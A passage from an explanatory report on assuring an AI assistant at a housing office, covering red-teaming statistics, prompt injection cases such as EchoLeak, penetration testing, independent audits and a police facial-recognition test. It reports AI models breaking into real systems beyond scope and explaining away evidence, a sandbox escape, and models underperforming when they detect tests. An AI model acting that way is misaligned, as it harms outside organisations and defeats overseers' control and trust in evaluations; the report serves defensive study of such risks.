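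Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed on every type of behaviour that participants tried to produce. The paper also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently calculated per user session, which could include several attempts. By that measure, direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, the subject of the housing office's third claim, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

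*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition on the same platform that used only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once on 13 of 37 behaviours. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

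The other models serve as a rough positive control. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours, so they clearly had some skill, which makes the 24 behaviours on which nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 better evidence of its robustness than if every model had resisted every attack. But the other models were easier to break. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers re-ran them on other models, while none that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Success against weak models is therefore limited evidence that participants were skilled enough to break a strong one.

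The competition also tested less than the number of attempts suggests. Zorz warns that a large set of red-team findings may be the same attack repeated. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but the successful attacks they kept for later tests still included 63 nearly identical ones, which together worked in 21 scenarios. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence. The paper's 95% interval for the success rate against agents that used tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow unless the attempts were independent.

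Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But participants had only one turn to succeed, and a real attacker might adapt over several.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures from a public challenge that ended on 27 November 2026, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Kahn reports that the company believes AI laboratories have made their models substantially more robust since its first contest in 2024, when skilled participants could usually break the best models within about a day. The success rates alone cannot establish that improvement, because the tasks, participants and models all changed between contests.

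### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have no sound basis. For example, a vendor may report that attackers succeeded against its model 2% of the time and against a competitor's 6% of the time. For such a comparison to be sound, they argue, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

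Many comparisons fail the first condition because the studies count successes differently. One published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 answers to each request and had a scoring program pick the most promising one, so a single harmful answer was usually enough to count as a success. For the second, they collected one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the methods.

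The housing office also has to choose between these measures. A rate per attempt may be suitable for an applicant who applies once, but the office would want to know whether at least one attempt is likely to succeed for the paid adviser with hundreds of applications.

The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

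Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge scores about 80% of the answers from each correctly. For the first system, the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. A tester comparing two systems therefore has to check the judge separately on each.

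Comparisons are more reliable when one team tests every system in the same way. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models, measuring what it would cost an attacker to break each model's safeguards reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but an attacker could break those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. These results could help the housing office choose a model, but the tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so the office would still have to test for planted text in its own system.

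### Models that recognise a test

A red-team exercise that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a red-team exercise and might still fail in use.

Positive controls may overstate how often testers would break an unsafe system that reacts to being tested. The testers could break 90% of the weakened copies because those copies don't react to testing, but succeed much less often against an equally unsafe system that does. If their success rate against that system were 45%, a clean campaign would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 9.

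Repeating the exercise may not help either. If half of all unsafe systems would recognise every campaign and behave well throughout, at least half of unsafe systems would produce a clean result, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 2, or 1 bit, even after a hundred campaigns. Kaur makes the general point that when one strategy of the model determines all the results, those results together cannot provide more evidence than knowing the strategy would.

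The office can make the exercise harder to recognise. Testers can put their letters among ordinary applications, submit them through the office's usual software, and give the invented applicants plausible names and histories. The model may still recognise the test, so the claim should not rest on red-team results alone if a steered decision would do serious harm. Some safeguards, such as software that prevents the assistant from changing a record, work whether or not the model recognises the test.

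### What the report must state

Published results often lack the details readers need to weigh them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, and the report did not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful one.

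Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for reporting a clean result. A shorter version, with a few additions that a deployer needs, might look like this for the housing office:

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An applicant who can submit letters and forms but cannot see the assistant's instructions |
| System | Model version, instructions, software for reading letters, safeguards and test dates |
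| Trials | Five two-day campaigns by different testers, with no shared notes |
| Attempts | 1,900 in total, listed separately from the trials |
| Definition of success | The planted text raises the advised priority by at least one band |
| Result | No successes in five campaigns |
| Positive control | Testers broke nine of ten weakened copies; 95% interval from 55% to nearly 100% |
| Success rate against safe systems | Assumed to be at most 10%, with reasons |
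| Required likelihood ratio | 20, with the costs and prior odds behind it, set before the exercise |
| Likelihood ratio achieved | About 32, using the low end of the interval for the positive control |
| Earlier exercises | Every previous campaign, the faults it found, the repairs and the retests |
| Gaps | No letters in Polish; no check on whether the model recognised the exercise |

The 10% assumption needs particular attention. If the testers would break 30% of safe systems instead, the ratio for the five campaigns would fall from 32 to about 9, well short of the required 20.

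The report should also state the claim that the result supports. Here, that could be "an applicant with this access is unlikely to change the advice that this version gives", which is weaker than the office's original claim that planted text cannot steer the assistant. Srivastava and colleagues advise repeating the exercise when the application's structure changes, so the report should list the changes that would require a repeat, starting with a new model version.

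## Penetration tests

Even if the assistant ignores every planted instruction, an outsider could still read the applications if the database is exposed. The housing office's fourth claim, that outsiders cannot reach the records, depends on the web form that applicants fill in, the officers' accounts, the server that stores the scanned letters and the connection to the vendor's model. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into these parts, within limits the office has set, and report how far they got.

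### From permission to retest

NIST's guidance on security testing covers planning, running the tests, analysing the findings and advising on repairs, according to Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. At the housing office, a test might go like this:

1. The office authorises the test in writing, since the same actions without permission could be a crime.
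2. It sets the scope: which machines and accounts the testers may attack, what they must not do and whom they call if something breaks.
3. The testers do reconnaissance, which means mapping the machines and services they can see, including any that the office has forgotten.
4. They look for weaknesses, such as old software or default passwords, and confirm each one by using it.
5. They show what an intruder could reach from there. A weak password on a disused server might lead to the database, where they open a few dummy records and stop.
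6. They rate the severity of each finding.
7. The office repairs the faults, starting with the worst.
8. The testers repeat their attacks, with variations, to check the repairs.

The scope needs particular care on a system in daily use, because even a large scan can slow the service down. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) arranged tests of a university network with about 8,000 machines. Their rules banned anything that might cause an outage, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts. Testers also could not touch any system off the approved list, including those of outside vendors and cloud providers.

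A rule like that would leave a gap at the housing office, because the model runs on the vendor's machines. The office can't authorise an attack on those machines, so it needs the vendor's permission or the vendor's own test report. If it gets neither, it should state in the assurance case which part of the route to the records nobody has tested.

A penetration test confirms which weaknesses are real, while an automated scan only lists possible ones. One AI agent in the university study reported that it had logged in with a default password, because the server had returned "OK". The login had actually failed, and the server had sent the agent back to the login page.

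Severity ratings help to decide what to repair first, but the total score can mislead. Lin and colleagues gave 8 points to a critical finding and 1 to a purely informational one, with further points for technical difficulty. On severity alone, eight informational findings would score as much as one critical flaw that exposes the database. The fourth claim fails if there is even one such flaw, however few other findings there are.

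Some financial firms in the UK undergo a more elaborate version called a threat-led test, in which the testers imitate the attackers the firm is most likely to face. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes gathering intelligence about those attackers before the break-in, then making repairs and holding a debrief afterwards. The regulator takes part. A housing office probably doesn't need all this, but it could also start by choosing a plausible attacker, such as a violent former partner looking for an applicant's new address.

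### How it differs from red-teaming a model

Red-teaming and penetration testing, the exercises for the office's third and fourth claims, test different things. Both involve people attacking a system with permission, and vendors sometimes sell them under the same name.

| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Servers, accounts, databases and the connections between them | What the assistant does with its input |
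| Method | Exploit faults in software, settings and passwords | Write letters and forms that might make the assistant misbehave |
| Example of a success | A tester reads another applicant's file | A letter raises an invented applicant's priority |
| Repeatability | Usually works every time until someone repairs the fault | May work in six runs out of ten |
| Claim it bears on | Outsiders cannot reach the records | Planted text cannot steer the assistant |

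A clean result from one test is therefore hardly any evidence for the claim the other is meant to support. The office could have a secure database and an assistant that obeys any applicant who writes "give this case top priority".

### What an AI system adds to the target

The assistant also gives an intruder more to attack. It needs access to the letters to summarise an application, and many such systems keep a searchable copy of the documents for the model to consult. The office may have protected the original database for years but given much less thought to securing this copy.

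The assistant also needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it fetch files and call the vendor's model. If its account can open all 40,000 applications when it needs only one at a time, anyone who steals its credentials can open all of them. If the assistant is connected to tools that send email or change records, an intruder can use those too.

The most unusual addition is text that the model may treat as instructions. Well-built ordinary software keeps its commands separate from the data it handles. A language model receives its standing instructions, the officer's request and the applicant's letter as one stretch of text, and developers have found no reliable way to make it follow only the first two. Security specialists have an older name for this problem, the confused deputy, which means a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. An outsider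 doesn't have to steal the assistant's key if text in a letter can get the assistant to use it for him.

### Lilli and EchoLeak

In 2026 a security start-up called CodeWall used an AI agent to probe Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The Stack reports that the agent broke in within two hours for $20. It found 22 entry points that required no login, one of which had a flaw that let an outsider insert commands into a database query. Web developers have known about this kind of flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. The exposed data reportedly included more than 46 million chat messages.

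McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it and said its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data or confidential client information. That doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, because a penetration test shows what an intruder could reach, while an investigation looks for signs of actual access. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, which limits what outsiders can verify.

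An ordinary penetration test was the right kind of test for this flaw, and a red team chatting with Lilli would probably have missed it. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who test such systems professionally, say that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often lie in the surrounding infrastructure. But CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that tests by outside firms had missed this one for more than two years. Price sells a competing service, so his claim needs some caution, though it fits the evidence below on how much testers differ.

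The AI made this old flaw more dangerous. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the same database held Lilli's standing instructions, so an intruder could have quietly changed how it answered 43,000 users. A similar flaw at the housing office would also undermine the other three claims, because changing the instructions would invalidate the tests that support them.

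CodeWall had no contract with McKinsey. Its AI picked the firm from large organisations that publish policies for reporting security flaws, and Price argued that following the policy counted as authorisation. An office with such a policy should state exactly which actions it permits.

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, by sending a user an email containing instructions for the assistant. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), the recipient didn't have to do anything. Copilot could then leak whatever it had access to, which SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* says included chat logs, stored files and Teams messages. Microsoft repaired the flaw, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without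 User Interaction*.

A red team that planted instructions in emails could have found EchoLeak, but a penetration test confined to passwords and software faults probably would have missed it, because the attacker never logged in to anything. The attack also had to bypass an ordinary web safeguard to send the data out, so it took both kinds of skill. If two teams work separately, one might show that an email can steer the assistant but see no way to get data out, while the other finds the weak safeguard and rates it as minor. The office should let the teams share their findings.

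Severity ratings can differ even for a known flaw. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows 7.5 (high). Only the higher score is based on the assumptions that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component and that the attacker can alter some data. An office that promised to repair only "critical" faults before launch could have launched with EchoLeak unrepaired under Intruder's rating, but not under INCIBE's.

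### Defeating the system's purpose

In July 2026 Allahbakhsh and colleagues argued that testers of AI systems should redefine penetration as getting the AI to violate one of the system's operational objectives by a route that a realistic attacker could use. Taking over a machine is only one such route.

One example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker puts text on a web page that the assistant will read while it investigates, telling it to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant downgrades a serious alert and no analyst sees it, the attacker has defeated the system without stealing a password or accessing a server. If testers carried out the same attack, a conventional report could still truthfully state that they had compromised nothing.

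To test for this, the office would first write down an objective precise enough to fail, such as "an applicant's letter must not change the priority of the case except through the facts it reports". The testers would then run cases with and without planted text, as in the red-team exercise. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results, which might look like this at the housing office:

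| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Planted text repeatedly raises the advised priority |
| Conditional penetration | It does so only in typed letters, not scanned ones |
| Behavioural susceptibility | It makes the summary more sympathetic but leaves the priority alone |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The assistant omits an eviction date when nobody is attacking it |
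| No observed penetration | None of the planted texts had any effect |

The fourth row keeps the definition from covering every mistake an AI system makes. For the last row, they say explicitly that the result applies only to the scenarios tested and does not establish that the system is secure.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues are right about the gap. A board that reads "penetration test: no findings" may well assume that somebody tried planted text, even if the scope listed only servers. But the new definition would also make the red-team exercise for the office's third claim a penetration test, so a buyer would learn even less from the name about what the testers did. The results would also depend heavily on who writes the objectives, because an attack that violates none of them doesn't count. And the proposal is supported by a worked example, not by results from real systems, so nobody yet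 knows whether tests designed this way find more.

The office can use the question without adopting the vocabulary. Its contract could list both "read a record without permission" and "change the advice on a case" as goals for the testers, whatever the exercise is called.

### Ten testers on one network

Lin and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on how much a penetration test's results depend on the tester. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack the same university network, starting with a student's access. Together they found 49 different valid weaknesses, but each found between 3 and 13. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

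The overlap is even smaller than that suggests. The ten people's valid findings add up to 69. If at least six people found each of the two common weaknesses, those two account for at least 12 findings, leaving at most 57 for the other 47 weaknesses. So at most 10 of the 47 had more than one finder, and at least 37 had exactly one.

Good and Turing, whose measure of evidence helped to weigh test results, also left a rule for this situation. The chance that the next finding is something new is roughly the share of findings so far that have turned up only once. Here that is at least 37 out of 69, or 54%. An eleventh tester's next finding would more likely than not have been one that all ten had missed. (The rule treats findings as random draws, which they aren't quite, so the figure is only a guide.)

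This matters most for the retest. An average tester found about seven weaknesses. If the university had hired only that person and fixed everything in the report, the retest could have found no problems while 42 known weaknesses remained open.

Although the ten testers produced different lists of weaknesses, each found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system. Any one of them would have refuted the claim that an intruder with a student's access could not take over a machine. If a network is badly defended, one tester is often enough to show it.

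A clean report is harder to interpret. Suppose the housing office's system has a single serious weakness that one tester in ten would find. One tester would then report nothing serious 90% of the time, compared with 100% if the weakness did not exist. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so a clean report is very weak evidence that the weakness is absent. Five testers working separately would all miss it 59% of the time. If eight testers in ten would find the weakness, a single clean report has a ratio of 5. The office doesn't know how hard any weakness it has would be to find, but it could plant a few of varying difficulty as positive controls to check which ones the testers detect.

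Ordinary tests may overlap more than these did. The participants actively worked for at most ten hours, while most commercial tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked.

The AI agents missed different weaknesses from the human testers. Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS, and its better version came second overall, with 9 of its 11 findings valid. It missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten people found, because exploiting it required clicking through a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that none of the ten people could, because their browsers would not open the page. The office might therefore learn more by spending the money for a second human tester on an agent instead.

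The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and with enough help it found each of them at least once. It could exploit the weaknesses but had not located them on its own. An office that wants a stronger test can give its testers the system's design documents and a list of every connected service, even though a real intruder would have to discover these.

Those agents ran on models from 2025. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports advice from the country's National Cyber Security Centre that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are now probably out of date. A clean penetration test can also go out of date, even if the office changes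 nothing, because an attacker may now be able to spend a few dollars to find weaknesses that were too laborious to find last year.

### AI as the tester

Testing firms use AI too, but mostly under close control. CREST, a professional body for such firms, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% use AI beyond experiments, most often for writing reports and assessments. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question lets AI carry out tests autonomously, although one commercial provider does.

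These numbers are small, and even if the 11 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to about 24% of regulated providers allowing it. The survey also focused on finance, and the cheaper firms that a housing office might hire may be less strict. Some answers are providers' opinions of their own product. For example, 86% of those using AI to imitate attackers say it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic. According to 蕃新聞's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, 92% think that checking the AI's output will be an essential skill over the next year.

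If a person must approve each step, the simulated attack slows down, and the defenders may have more time to notice it than a real attacker would give them. The test report should record these delays. It should also state whether the office's data went to an outside AI service, which 92% of the providers think requires the client's explicit approval.

Events earlier in the year suggest why regulated firms are cautious. Anthropic reported in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to run on sealed practice networks. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.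 Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and the third scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the faulty set-up. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and judged the models more harshly, finding that they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. None of the instructions had said which systems were in scope. When researchers re-ran parts of one model's attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

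These exercises tested the models' capabilities without the safeguards of released products, so they don't show how often a commercial testing agent would go out of scope. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A provider could not rule out a rate like that from its own record. If its agent had stayed in scope through 500 jobs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, more than a hundred times the rate Anthropic found.

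The office should therefore ask how the provider enforces the scope. A list of permitted addresses in the agent's instructions is not enough, and the network itself should block everything else. Network blocks can fail too. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Someone therefore has to monitor the test and be able to stop it. In the university study, a researcher followed each agent's actions while the IT staff monitored the network, and the researchers could kill the program, shut down its machine or cut the connection. No agent left the permitted scope.

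Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the break-in until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. The housing office can check whether it would notice a break-in by comparing its penetration testers' log with the alerts its staff received. If the testers opened 200 dummy records without setting off an alarm, a year without alarms is poor evidence that nobody else has broken in.

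## Independent technical assessments

The housing office has chosen, paid and instructed everyone who has tested its assistant so far. Its managers want to launch, its officers decided which facts are decisive, and the penetration testers would like to work for it again. The results may still be right, but a board or a regulator could reasonably ask for an assessment by someone with no stake in the outcome.

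### What an outsider adds

A pass is weaker evidence when the assessor has an interest in passing the system. If a neutral assessor approves 90% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, like a clean result from the better of the two red-team campaigns. An assessor who hopes the system will pass might approve 95% of sound systems and 50% of faulty ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.9.

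Unlike a pass, a failure is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from the hopeful assessor than from the neutral one. The hopeful assessor fails 50% of faulty systems and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 10, compared with 9 for the neutral assessor. The office's board can therefore accept a failure reported by its own staff without an outside check, and spend its money on outsiders to check the good results.

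According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), managers at the companies that build the most capable models may press safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves. Government institutes in the UK and the US, working as outside testers, have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

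Outsiders may also have skills the organisation lacks. A housing officer can recognise a decisive fact, but probably can't write a good prompt injection or work out a confidence interval.

Independent assessors can check the design of a test as well as its result. Suppose the two officers found 9 failures in the 1,000 summaries, within the pass mark of 12, but overlooked another 9 because both habitually skip the same kind of letter. With 18 failures, the assistant should have failed. An outsider who re-read 100 of the 991 summaries that passed would have about a 38% chance of finding none of the overlooked failures. Cutting that chance to 5% would mean re-reading about 280 files, which would take more than 90 hours. It would be quicker to ask how the officers drew up their lists of facts, and to give them some files with known omissions.

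### Independence and access

An assessor's independence depends on who pays, who sets the scope and who decides what to publish. A foundation might pay for an assessment even though the developer can block its publication. Readers who see three favourable assessments of that developer can't tell how many unfavourable ones, if any, it blocked.

Assessors also differ in how much access they have. Some can use only the public product, while others can also see internal records such as test logs and interview staff, or examine the model's parameters and details of its training. Researchers who test a public chatbot don't need its developer's cooperation, but they can't see which safety tests it failed before launch. The developer's staff can see that information but have an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to have both independence and access, and reserve the term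 "frontier AI auditing" for outside checks based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

The housing office can give an assessor its files, its instructions to the assistant, its logs and time with its officers, but not access to the internals of the vendor's model. The lack of access hardly matters for the claim about omissions, because the test compares finished summaries with full files. It matters more for planted text, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it, and access to the internals would give the assessor another way to check for this.

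### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditors accepted without checking.

| Level | What the assessor takes on trust | Is it feasible now? | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes, as the peak of current practice | Mainly what a particular system is like |
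| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Also something about risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Less again | No | More about the company's systems, processes and risks, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Least of all, since the assessor does not assume the company is honest | No | That the company has not deceived the assessor about anything that matters |

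A developer might claim that a monitoring program checks everything its AI agents do. An assessor who relied on the company could read a description of the program and its test results. One with more access could sample the logs and interview the people who respond to alerts. To rule out deception, the assessor would also have to establish that nobody had edited the logs and that no unmonitored copy of the model was running elsewhere. This hypothetical example suggests why Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for now and call for research and pilots.

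They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for leading models in general and AAL-2 for the companies furthest ahead. Several work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for this work. The levels would be useful even to a sceptic, because an assessor who has to state the level also has to admit what that level leaves unchecked.

Brundage and colleagues cover developers but not companies that only deploy models. They argue, however, that an audit of a company further down the supply chain would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model. This condition seems too strong for a claim like the 2% omission limit, which an assessor can test directly. The argument is more persuasive for claims about rare or hidden behaviour, where the deployer's tests are weakest.

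### The police facial-recognition test

UK police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month to identify people in pictures from sources such as CCTV and mobile phones. The database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. *Summary* (2025), the government's account of the test, reports that the Home Office (the interior ministry) bought the face-matching algorithm from Cognitec and commissioned independent testing in winter 2023. The software had been in use since at least 2021, when the search function was last upgraded.

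The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test and describes its design in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Most of the photographs were ordinary snapshots and selfies. NPL searched them against about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly by sex and among the same three ethnic groups.

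In 3,513 searches, the database also held a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, so the algorithm should have found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false. The algorithm scores how similar two faces are, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns no match. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the share of the 3,914 searches that returned at least one false match.

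| Group | False matches at threshold 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match. The person at risk is usually the one whose custody photograph is wrongly matched, who could become a suspect. The false match rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

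NPL searched with about ten pictures of each volunteer, so the results were not independent. NPL estimates the standard error of the overall 2.7% at 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. That implies a design effect of nearly 4, so the test is about as informative as a thousand independent searches. For the 60 Black women, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The White figure of 0.04% appears to come from a single volunteer, so the ratio of 5.5 to 0.04 is not a precise measure of bias. The difference itself is not in doubt, because chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tests.

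NPL's rule that a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant is harder to accept. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false-match rate of 1.2% and White people had none, but NPL judged the variation too small to assess as significant. Under this rule, a tester could make almost any system appear equitable by recruiting fewer volunteers. Testers could avoid this problem by setting a limit on the size of the difference and recruiting enough volunteers to detect a breach.

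The police also can't infer from these results how often false matches occur in their own searches. The real database has about 100 times as many photographs, and each one adds a chance of a false match. If that chance were the same for every photograph and independent, a rate of 2.7% would rise to about 94%. The real figure is probably lower, because false matches tend to cluster on certain faces, and the people in the database are a different mix. The test photographs were mostly clear, whereas a picture from a street camera may not be.

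### The response to the police test

According to the government's *Summary*, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold the police use, when that person is in the database. In NPL's figures, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At 0.85, it would have found the right person in 97.4% of searches, and false matches would have fallen from 2.7% to 0.2%.

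Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Some of the suspects the more accurate version left out may have been false matches, but it could also have missed real ones, especially in blurred pictures. NPL tested with clear photographs, so its results can't be used to estimate how many.

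The Home Office responded by buying another algorithm. It said an independent tester had found this algorithm usable at settings with "no significant demographic variation". Given NPL's rule, the number of people who took part in that test matters when judging the result. The Home Office planned to try the algorithm in operation in early 2026. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the government asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the tested version of Cognitec's software dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had since updated it several times.

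Officials also relied on a trained operator and an investigating officer to review every possible match, and the police said they were confident that this protected the public. NPL expressly left the operators out of its test, so its report provides no evidence that the review works. The police could have tested the operators by giving them a set of false matches and counting how many they accepted. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

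NPL had no product to sell, and it found a fault that was unwelcome to its client. But the client ran the system and published the results, on 4 December 2025, about two years after commissioning the work. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Independent findings can't protect anyone if only the client has them, so the housing office's contract should say who else receives the results, and when.

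### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

NPL measured how often an algorithm made a known kind of mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, did the harder job of reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. That part, which is much like an assurance case, concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", resembles the additional claim Bloomfield and Rushby require, that the parts of an argument cover the whole. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The company had previously called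 it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

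Those positions are compatible, because a claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is weak. A board needs to know both whether the claim is true and how strong the evidence is. If Anthropic's methods would also rate most of the more dangerous models "low", readers of its report are relying mostly on their prior beliefs about the models.

METR agrees that the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage. That conclusion may no longer hold when Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its analysis. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach validity conditions to their findings, so that a finding expires when one of its assumptions fails. Here the condition would be that no model in use is substantially more capable than those in the report.

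Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked from that document alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. They checked Anthropic's argument but ran no new tests on its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

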